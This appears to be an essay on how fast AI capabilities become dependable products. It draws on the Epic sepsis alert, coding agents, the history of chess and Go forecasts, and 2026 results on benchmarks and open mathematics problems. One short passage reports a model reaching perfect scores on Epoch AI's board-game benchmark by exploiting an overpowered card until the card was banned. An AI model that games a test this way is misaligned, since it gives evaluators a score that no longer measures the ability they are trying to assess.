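The other product did well in tests of the actual job. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the US, sold a program that warned doctors when a patient was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites it as a tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. During development, one of the program's inputs was whether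 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It had therefore partly learned to detect when a doctor suspected sepsis, and a warning doesn't help a doctor who already suspects it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan found the problem in 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program. At their hospital it raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Epic overhauled the program the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Neither of these products used a modern language model, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do in medicine. But the sepsis program passed its tests because the tests were flawed, and a better model can pass for the same reason.

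### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| Product | Cost of an error | Check before the output takes effect | What people do | Time from demo to dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Injury or death | None | Help remotely when the car asks | 10 years to a small service, about 15 to a large one |
| Coding agents | Low until release | Tests and review | Set tasks, review results | 1 to 2 years, with supervision |
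| Screen-operating agents | From nothing to lost money or data | Partial | Watch and confirm | Supervised use within months, still little daily use |
| Watson for cancer | Harm to a patient | A specialist's judgement | Make the final decision | Never |
| Epic's sepsis warning | A missed infection | None for an alert that never comes | Respond to alerts | Widely used before it was dependable, then overhauled |

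Private testing explains the difference between coding agents and self-driving cars better than the damage their errors can do, because software errors can also be very damaging. A bad release of Bun could have broken programs on millions of computers. But a coding agent's errors do almost no harm until somebody releases the code, so developers can let it fail thousands of times in private. A car on a public road has no such stage. Simulators provide one, but only for situations that their designers thought to include or that the cars have already met.

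This also changes how reliable the model itself has to be. Suppose a coding agent gets 70% of changes right, and tests and reviewers catch 99% of the bad ones. Of the changes that get through, 99.6% are good, which is more than two nines, even though the model alone achieves less than one. A driverless car's own hardware and software have to achieve all five or six nines per mile, except in cases where the car stops and asks for help.

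Having a person review a product's output doesn't guarantee that the product will succeed. Doctors made the final decision with both medical products, and both still failed. Checking Watson's advice on a complicated cancer took nearly as much expertise as forming an independent opinion, so even correct advice saved little time, and the wrong advice was dangerous. Doctors could check the sepsis program's alerts, but not the two-thirds of sepsis cases that triggered none. Human review helps most when checking is much quicker than doing the job and reviewers can see the failures.

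By these standards, many tasks that language models do badly today should become products quickly once the models improve, because people can review a document or spreadsheet before using it. Long delays should occur where the output takes effect immediately, errors are hard to see, or only an expert could judge the result. Five cases are too few to prove this, and a different selection might show a different pattern. But the same divide appears within programming, where the .NET team's agent did far better at routine cleanup than at work that needed judgement about a program's design.

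### Falling prices and rising bills

A product can work and still cost too much. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's cars worked but weren't yet economical. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the AI use behind the Bun rewrite would cost about $12,700 after one year and about $1,000 after two.

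Lower prices can also improve reliability. Sumner paid for two AI reviewers for every change, and if prices fell 13-fold, the same budget would cover many more attempts and reviews. The gain depends on the quality of the checks, as Heumann's first month showed. Self-driving cars benefit much less, because most of their cost is in vehicles, sensors, depots and staff.

Even so, AI bills have been rising, because the 13-fold figure is for a fixed score and customers keep moving to better models and longer tasks. A million tokens of output cost about $1.25 from a small OpenAI model and about $30 from GPT-5.5, according to Jacobs's *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*. GitHub used to charge the same for a quick question as for hours of agent work, and absorbed much of the difference. On 1 June it began charging by use, and some developers used a large part of their monthly allowance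 in a day. Uber reportedly used up its AI budget in four months, according to Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026).

Heumann's project shows how large these subsidies can be. It cost about €1,200 in flat-rate subscriptions, but the same use would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at the per-token prices companies pay. A hobbyist could afford the project only because the AI companies charged less than 1% of their list price. Some of the rapid adoption of coding agents may therefore have depended on prices that won't last. But if list prices fell 13-fold a year, they would reach the subsidised level in about two years.

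### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the effects of AI more than how fast its capabilities grow. Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients won't see most of the benefit until testing gets faster too. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

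This claim is about what happens after capabilities arrive. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and their view is compatible with every doubling on METR's chart. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not quite understand it.

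Surveys from early 2026 seem to show that AI has been slow to change workplaces. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study in which 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll for the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees said their workplace had adopted AI, about the same as in the quarter before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that adoption felt "surprisingly slow" considering what was possible.

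Patel argued instead, in a December 2025 essay, that organisations are slow to adopt AI because it still can't do enough, and called slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky and new employees take months to become useful. An AI system that could do everything a good employee does would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. On this view, firms now have to write instructions and redesign work around an agent's weaknesses to make up for what the models lack, and they will have to do less of this as models become more capable.

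The surveys can't settle this, because both sides predict low adoption of systems that are only partly capable. Faster, Please! doubts that METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview will by itself persuade large companies to hand over control. The companies may be right to wait for a model that fails less than half the time.

The case histories are more informative, and they partly support both sides. At Microsoft, better setup instructions helped raise the coding agent's success rate from 41.7% to about 71% over ten months. The organisation's adaptation therefore mattered a great deal, although the models probably improved too. According to Waymo's own data, its cars have been safer than human drivers for years, but they still operate in only a few cities, partly because each city requires vehicles, depots and often permission from regulators. A more capable driving system would need less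 mapping and remote help, but Waymo would still have to supply cars to each city.

Bun and Scion support the reply. One engineer rewrote a widely used program in 11 days without any company reorganising, and seven people moved all of Anthropic to a new system in five months while the amount of code merged each day grew tenfold. Business Standard explains such cases by saying that programmers built the technology for people like themselves. Programmers also had tests, version histories and a culture of review long before AI, so much of the adaptation was already in place. A hospital or a law firm would have to build the equivalent first.

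The reply seems right about some obstacles but not others. More capable models can remove the need for careful instructions, constant supervision and redesigned workflows, which compensate for the models' weaknesses. But they can't by themselves provide a fleet of cars, replace the years that patients must spend in a trial, or grant regulatory approval. The strongest version of the reply is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would overcome those obstacles too. Kapoor and colleagues call that view technological determinism. These case histories can't test it, because they all involve systems that people could still outperform at part of the job.

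## Chess and Go: what was predicted and what happened

Predictions about computer chess have been wrong in both directions. A philosopher, several strong players and a world champion all doubted computers that later won. Chess is therefore the standard example for one premise of the argument for rapid progress, that people who say machines will never do something are usually wrong. But the best-known early forecast about computer chess was about 30 years too optimistic.

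### Forecasts about chess

In a 1957 talk, published the next year with Allen Newell, AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon citing as evidence one computer that played a fair game of checkers and several others that played chess at a basic level. No computer beat a reigning champion in a standard match until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½.

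In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle calculate the whole game of chess, because chess is finite, though people often remember him as having said that computers would never play it. He wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and pointed out that Newell and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice. But he also put chess and Go among the activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent", and thought that significant progress on them would need an entirely different kind of computer.

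In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, describes arranging the game. A newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess, and Dreyfus fairly protested that the remark was a statement of fact, not a prediction. He had called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), so beating him didn't take a strong program.

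Papert's better objection was that Dreyfus's theory had failed within two years if Mac Hack counted as significant progress. If only a champion would count, the theory gave no reason to call researchers deluded for expecting computers to reach ordinary human ability. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Deep Blue, a digital computer with vastly more capacity, did do better 32 years after Dreyfus's paper.

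David Levy, a Scottish International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet the AI researcher John McCarthy in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* reports that he beat Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½ in 1978 and Cray Blitz by 4–0 in 1984, then lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989. Chess 4.7 won one game in 1978, so programs took 11 years to go from winning a single game against Levy to winning every game of a match.

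Levy also predicted in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right. He was wrong to write that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Experts were still divided in 1984, when a panel at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

Other sceptics were mistaken about what chess requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Kasparov told a French magazine in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, and linked chess to intuition and imagination. Before the first Deep Blue match, in February 1996, he said it was to some extent a defence of the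 whole human race. He lost the first game but won the match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, won the rematch 15 months later.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957–58 | Computer champion within ten years | Champion lost a match in 1997 | About 30 years too early |
| McCarthy | 1968 | A program beats Levy by 1978 | Deep Thought did in 1989 | 11 years too early |
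| Levy | 1968 | No program beats him by 1978 | None did | None |
| Levy | 1973 | A computer champion is science fiction | 1997 | Wrong after 24 years |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | Unbeatable chess needs general intelligence | Deep Blue only played chess | Wrong after 18 years |
| Kasparov | 1989 | No machine will ever beat him | Lost a game in 1996 and a match in 1997 | Wrong after 7 to 8 years |
| Piet Hut, on Go | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or longer | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | About 80 years too late |

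A forecast of "never" has no date, so the table can only show how long it took for the forecast to be proved wrong. This makes the sceptics' errors look smaller than they were.

Forecasts got better once programs were close to the top human players. By the end of 1989, the programs Deep Thought and Hitech had both beaten grandmasters. *ComputerChess History*, written in 1990, said that defeating Kasparov was inevitable but might take a few more years, and it took seven. This fits Erdil's view of when extrapolation works.

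### What a rating means

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The ratio E/(1 − E), which works like betting odds, grows tenfold with every 400 points and doubles with every 120.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019. The table applies that pace to a program overtaking a champion whose rating stays fixed.

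| Program's rating compared with the champion's | Program's expected score | Time before or after they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 800 lower | 1% | 21 years before |
| 400 lower | 9% | 11 years before |
| 200 lower | 24% | 5 years before |
| Equal | 50% | – |
| 200 higher | 76% | 5 years after |
| 400 higher | 91% | 11 years after |
| 800 higher | 99% | 21 years after |

The program improved at a steady pace, but a champion who judged its progress only by results would have seen almost none for decades and then lost a comfortable lead in about ten years. The program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against the champion grow exponentially, and its expected score follows an S-curve. Epoch AI's index follows the same pattern.

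Reliability also took a long time. Chess programs gained 37.6 rating points a year, and at that rate their odds against the same champion double every 3.2 years and grow tenfold every 10.6 years. Each further nine of expected score, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about that long. On the OSWorld test of computer use, the odds of success doubled almost ten times as fast, so chess is a poor guide to the pace of progress today, even if the shape of the curve is similar.

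### Steady ratings from exponential hardware

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, replies and further replies. With ten options at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Practical programs skip many of these. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a program must run about six times faster to search one level deeper. In experiments in the 1970s, an extra level added roughly 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that.

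Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by programs grew by 38% a year. At that rate it grows sixfold in about five and a half years, enough to search one level deeper. A gain of 200 points every five and a half years is 36 points a year, very close to the pace they measured. Exponential growth in computing power produced a steady rise in ratings because the number of positions to examine also grows exponentially with depth.

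The next table combines ratings from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), from Grace, and from *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). The 2012 paper calls the rise in ratings strikingly linear. The last column extends the 38% growth rate from 1957, so it doesn't describe the particular machines.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating | Computing power on the 38% trend (1957 = 1) |
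|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 | 1 |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,500 | 25 |
| 1980 | Best programs | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 7 million |
| 2011 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,200 | 36 million |
| 2020 | Best program | 3,558 | 650 million |

The earliest ratings are rough guesses, and the later ones come from games between computers, so it is uncertain how they compare with human ratings. The steady rise in ratings is easier to trust. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018 in the ratings of a Swedish association that tests programs against one another. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress. It came when the association switched to faster computers just as a much better program took the lead.

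Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in chess ratings came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points, and that computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. But software improved over the same decades, so some of the gains that appear to come from hardware can be due to better programs. When they compared changes in computing power and ratings instead of levels, the estimate fell to 93 points and computing power explained only 3% of the variation.

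*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports matches between older and newer versions of the chess program Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30 to 50% of recent progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a finding that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary 1994 computer. Simon's forecast therefore failed partly because nobody had yet written the right software.

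### From amateur to champion

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level in 1957 to passing the top human rating in 2006. It uses 2006 rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because one six-game match didn't prove that Deep Blue was stronger overall. Mac Hack beat an amateur in 1967, 30 years before Deep Blue's win and 39 years before programs passed the top human rating.

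Simon's date required programs to gain about 200 points a year, more than five times the pace they achieved. A forecaster in 1967 who drew a line through the first two ratings in the table would have projected 70 points a year and a program at 2,800, roughly champion level, in 1986. That is much better than Simon's guess, but still 11 years too early for Deep Blue. The long-run pace of 37.6 points a year would have given 2002, between Deep Blue's win and the 2006 crossover. But nobody knew that pace in 1967, and a forecaster would also have had to assume that hardware would keep improving for another 35 years.

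*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* notes that by 2005 a chess program on an ordinary 1,200 MHz processor had surpassed human level, only eight years after IBM had needed a supercomputer to do so. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain why the leading developers lost their advantage. The share of games a program wins against people can't exceed 100%, so developers with small budgets eventually get almost as close to that limit as those with large ones. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. A program's strength relative to other programs has no such obvious limit, and extra computing power can keep improving it.

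Even chess ratings may eventually stop rising. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses an argument that no player or program will ever be rated much above 4,000, however much computing power it has. Ratings depend on results, and near-perfect players would mostly draw with each other.

### Go

After one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in more than 130,000, so searching every option becomes impractical much sooner in Go. Strong Go programs also had trouble judging who was ahead. Two months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016.

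Hardware growth explains part of Hut's error. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. That increase would take 28 years at 38% growth a year, but the computing power used by Go programs had doubled every year since 1990, and at that rate it takes 13. Methods also changed. In 2006 programmers introduced a search that explores promising moves by sampling possible continuations, and AlphaGo added neural networks that learned to suggest moves and judge positions. Anyone who assumed that Go programs would keep working like Deep Blue would have got the date badly wrong.

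Go programs still took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that they had passed beginner level by 1987 and reached the top in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. But in 2006 the best programs had only reached the level of an advanced amateur, and only on a small board, so most of the progress that mattered to professionals came in the last ten years of that period.

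### Humans and computers as a team

Dreyfus made one forecast in 1965 that turned out well. He wrote that a chess player who could ask a machine to work out the details of promising lines would be a formidable opponent. Kasparov tried this in a 1998 match in Spain where both players used computers. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions each program should examine and which program's analysis to trust.

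The advantage ended around 2014, about 17 years after Deep Blue's win, according to a personal web page, *ai chess*, though no single match settled the matter. The page explains that the program could have used a person's thinking time to search deeper, and that overruling a modern program is almost always a mistake.

The same reviewer can go from useful to harmful. For example, suppose they replace 80% of a program's bad moves with good ones, but also replace 5% of its good moves with bad ones.

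| Program's bad moves per 100 | Bad moves the reviewer fixes | Good moves the reviewer spoils | Bad moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 5.15 |

Chess programs now make so few mistakes that most of a human reviewer's objections to their moves are wrong, even though the reviewer is no worse than before. The same could happen to people who review AI's work in other fields. Chess is an extreme case, though, because everything relevant is on the board. A lawyer or an engineer often knows things about the client or the project that nobody has written down, and that knowledge can keep human review useful for longer.

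Professional chess has survived computers that play far better than people. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, reports that Stockfish is now rated about 3,653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. Elite players prepare with programs and then try to surprise each other. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argue that AI has improved human play instead of replacing it. This may not carry over to other work, because chess fans pay to watch people compete, while most employers and customers care mainly about the result.

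### How far the analogy goes

Chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, since a program can play itself millions of times without harming anyone. Some of the work people now want from AI shares these features.

| Task | Fixed rules | Quick automatic check | Harmless practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Unlimited |
| Proofs in a formal language | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker | Unlimited, given enough problems |
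| Rewriting a program that has thorough tests | Mostly | Mostly | Plentiful |
| Driving | Partly | Only for obvious errors | Mostly in simulators |
| Commissioned design work | No | No, the client decides | Limited by human judges |
| Treating cancer | No | No, results can take years | Very little |

The history of chess is good evidence that a present failure at tasks in the first three rows isn't a permanent limit. It is much weaker evidence for the other tasks, and Dreyfus explained why. He wrote that a finite set of concepts settles every possible chess position. But someone betting on a horse race may need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list in advance every fact that could matter.

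Dreyfus was also too pessimistic about tasks like that. He thought digital computers could not translate language in context, solve riddles or recognise varied and distorted patterns, but language models now do all three on digital hardware. He was closer to the truth about method, because programmers never managed to write out rules for these abilities, and progress came from networks that learned from examples. AI also improved quickly at commissioned design work in 2026, judging by the Remote Labor Index. These examples, rather than the history of chess, show that AI can improve quickly at tasks unlike chess.

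The analogy also fails in AI's favour. Deep Blue's skill didn't transfer to anything else, so its win was little evidence of when computers would write a letter or diagnose a disease. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it had to learn each game separately. A single language model can write programs, translate and answer medical questions, and training on one kind of task can improve its performance on others. Hofstadter was wrong that the best chess player would need general abilities, but developers now build models that have many of them. Success at one task is therefore better evidence about the next than it was in 1997.

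## The record of dismissals and forecasts

Sceptics of AI make at least three different claims, which go wrong in different ways. Some say that a machine that fails at a task now will never do it. Some say only that a failing machine doesn't matter yet. Others say, after a machine succeeds, that the task never needed intelligence. People who cite chess against today's sceptics tend to treat all doubt about AI as a single mistake.

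### Never, not yet, and "that isn't thinking"

It is reasonable to say a machine will never do something when the claim rests on more than its failure so far. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and better computers won't change that. A weaker argument is that the machine lacks something the task requires, such as a body or the right data. This argument can be sound, but the failures of today's machines don't test whether the task really requires the missing thing.

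How long a decision has to last determines whether it can safely ignore an AI system that still fails at most tasks. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A firm choosing software for the next three months could safely ignore that agent, but somebody choosing a career in design could not, because the best agent a year later completed 41.3% of the projects.

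The AI effect is the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had said around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and Hofstadter printed a version of the remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as Tesler's Theorem. The habit hides sceptics' mistakes, because someone who said that translation requires understanding can drop the requirement once a program translates well, without admitting an error.

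It can be reasonable to change one's mind in this way. A test stands in for an ability that people care about, so if a machine passes without having the ability, the test was poor. After Deep Blue, for example, Hofstadter had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. This argument is convincing when the critic can name something that the test was supposed to guarantee and the machine still can't do. It is stronger if the critic then names a new test before anyone knows the result.

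### Claims about what language models cannot do

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would fail. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly 14 months later. Almost all of its pre-training data dated from before the podcast, so it probably didn't copy the answer from there. Either some text does explain the point or a model can infer it from many descriptions of moving things. LeCun's broader view, that language models are a poor route to understanding the physical world, is still open.

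Nouha Dziri and colleagues were more careful in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and argued that accuracy can fall rapidly as a problem takes more steps. They were right that errors compound, but their argument doesn't show how high the success rate per step can go, or whether a model has to do the multiplication itself. Reasoning models write out and check the intermediate steps, and models that can run code can use it to multiply.

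In May 2026 Marcus made a checkable forecast, a "strong intuition" that Claude Mythos would complete under 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, perhaps under 10%. Claude Fable 5, released the next month, completed 15.8%, so this was a good estimate of what the best models could do at the time. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had more than doubled that score. Marcus had made only a "not yet" claim, that the number of full human jobs replaced by AI would stay small "at least for now", but his figures for the index were out of date within about half a year.

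Two other claims from the middle of 2026 have lasted better. One concerns whether models learn from experience. Epoch AI built a benchmark in which a model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and takes notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game, and that it consists almost entirely of cards, so a model's weakness at spatial reasoning hardly affects the result. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence of learning. The models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert players.

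In October Epoch AI added that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch banned the card. This is the AI effect in its most defensible form, because the score no longer measured what Epoch wanted to know, which was whether a model gets better with practice. The July finding about practice still stands, though a model that gets a perfect score straight away has no room to improve.

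Newer models are better at games. Epoch reports that models could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire months earlier, while newer ones win more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. That improvement comes from training new models. A person who keeps failing at a job usually improves within weeks, but this test suggests that a customer whose AI agent keeps failing may have to wait for the next release.

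The other claim is about research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based group gave leading agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When criticized, they mostly added caveats to their existing work.

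Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But the diagnosis of weak judgement matches the results of METR's evaluation-design task in November, where even the best designs were only borderline. The group also means the "yet" in its title, since it wants to repeat the exercise on newer models and doesn't claim to have found a limit.

### Open problems in mathematics

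Mathematics has the fastest reversal on record. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said of the hardest problems AI could solve: "overall, it's about the level of a contest problem" (Epoch AI podcast, quoted in Alberto, *The Month AI Conquered Math*, 2026). That was a fair description, since The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reported the same month that AI attempts on the open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős succeeded 1 to 2% of the time, mostly on easier ones. Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach.

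In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of them in full and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of a product that OpenAI already sells. The paper very roughly estimates the cost per result at $100 to $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

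djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The record for a full year had been four.

For comparison, AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated that they had a half-life of about 100 years, with roughly the same chance of a solution in any year. At that rate, people would solve 1 − 2^(−0.5/100), or 0.35%, of open conjectures in six months, which is about a third of one problem in 100. The count of 32 is more than 90 times higher. This multiple is rough because the two lists differ and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

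Counts of AI's results don't support the dismissal that AI is only good at finding counterexamples, a task said to take patience more than insight. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in the October release.

A more reasonable objection is that the results don't matter yet outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he thinks anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses, since mathematicians who absorbed the new ideas would find uses for some of them.

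The Riemann hypothesis is a hard case for the AI effect because people had named it as a test in advance, so nobody can now say that it was easy. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Tao saying in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, calling the hypothesis the obvious canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

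But it may be a poor test of general ability. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI provided some evidence for that in the same month, when it found that none of six leading models met its standard for employees on any of the tasks it tried. The company's strongest internal models were not among the six, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, sceptics can fairly say that models are much better at proofs than at office work, and the gap is measurable.

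Two Fields medallists, Tao and Timothy Gowers, foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, but both allowed far more time than it needed. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* (online by December 2025), Tao predicted that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures "in the next few years" and that a few of the solved ones might be high-profile. Gowers predicted in 2000 that within a century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure mathematics. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that he now finds it "not particularly pleasant" when a model solves, on its first attempt, a problem he has spent a long time on.

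### Optimists who were wrong

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The technical part of his forecast soon came true for some narrow tasks. In 2017, researchers at Stanford reported a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the radiologists they compared it with.

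Radiologists did not become unnecessary, however. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A student who started medical school in the US in 2016 could have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025, so following Hinton's advice would have meant giving up a profession that was still hiring. Like the "not yet" mistake, this would have been a decision that lasts for decades, but based on an overconfident forecast instead of a snapshot.

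Amodei made a similar forecast about programming in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. That autumn he said the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. It had not come true for software in general, and even at AI companies, engineers still chose the tasks and reviewed the results. The missed promises about self-driving cars are further examples of such errors.

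### Why lists of bad predictions prove little

Suppose that there are 100 tasks AI can't do. A sceptic predicts that AI will never do any of them, and an optimist predicts that it will do all of them within five years. Five years later, AI can do 40. Each side can now publish an accurate list of the other's mistakes, with 40 by the sceptic and 60 by the optimist. Someone who had given each task a 40% chance would have been exactly right on average but would appear on neither list, because people rarely remember a forecast of 40%.

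The lists of dismissals and forecasts also grow differently. Even a correct claim that AI will never do something can only be recorded as not yet refuted, because it could still fail later. A forecast with a date fails on that date if the event hasn't happened, but may later be counted as a late success, as with computer chess.

News about AI is selective too. Tao warned in January that failed attempts on mathematical problems rarely get published while successes go viral, so finding the 1 to 2% success rate took a database of all attempts. OpenAI's October release has the same weakness. Its agents got results on 9% of about 4,000 problems, but according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company released no data on which problems the agents failed to solve.

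Analogies have the same problem as lists. Marcus accuses people who extend METR's chart of the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double in weight in four months, but it won't keep doubling until college. At that pace, it would weigh a trillion pounds at age 12. The joke works because everybody has seen many people grow up and knows roughly when they stop growing. There is only one history of language models, so the analogy shows that the growth will end but doesn't help estimate when.

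### Forecasts that somebody scored

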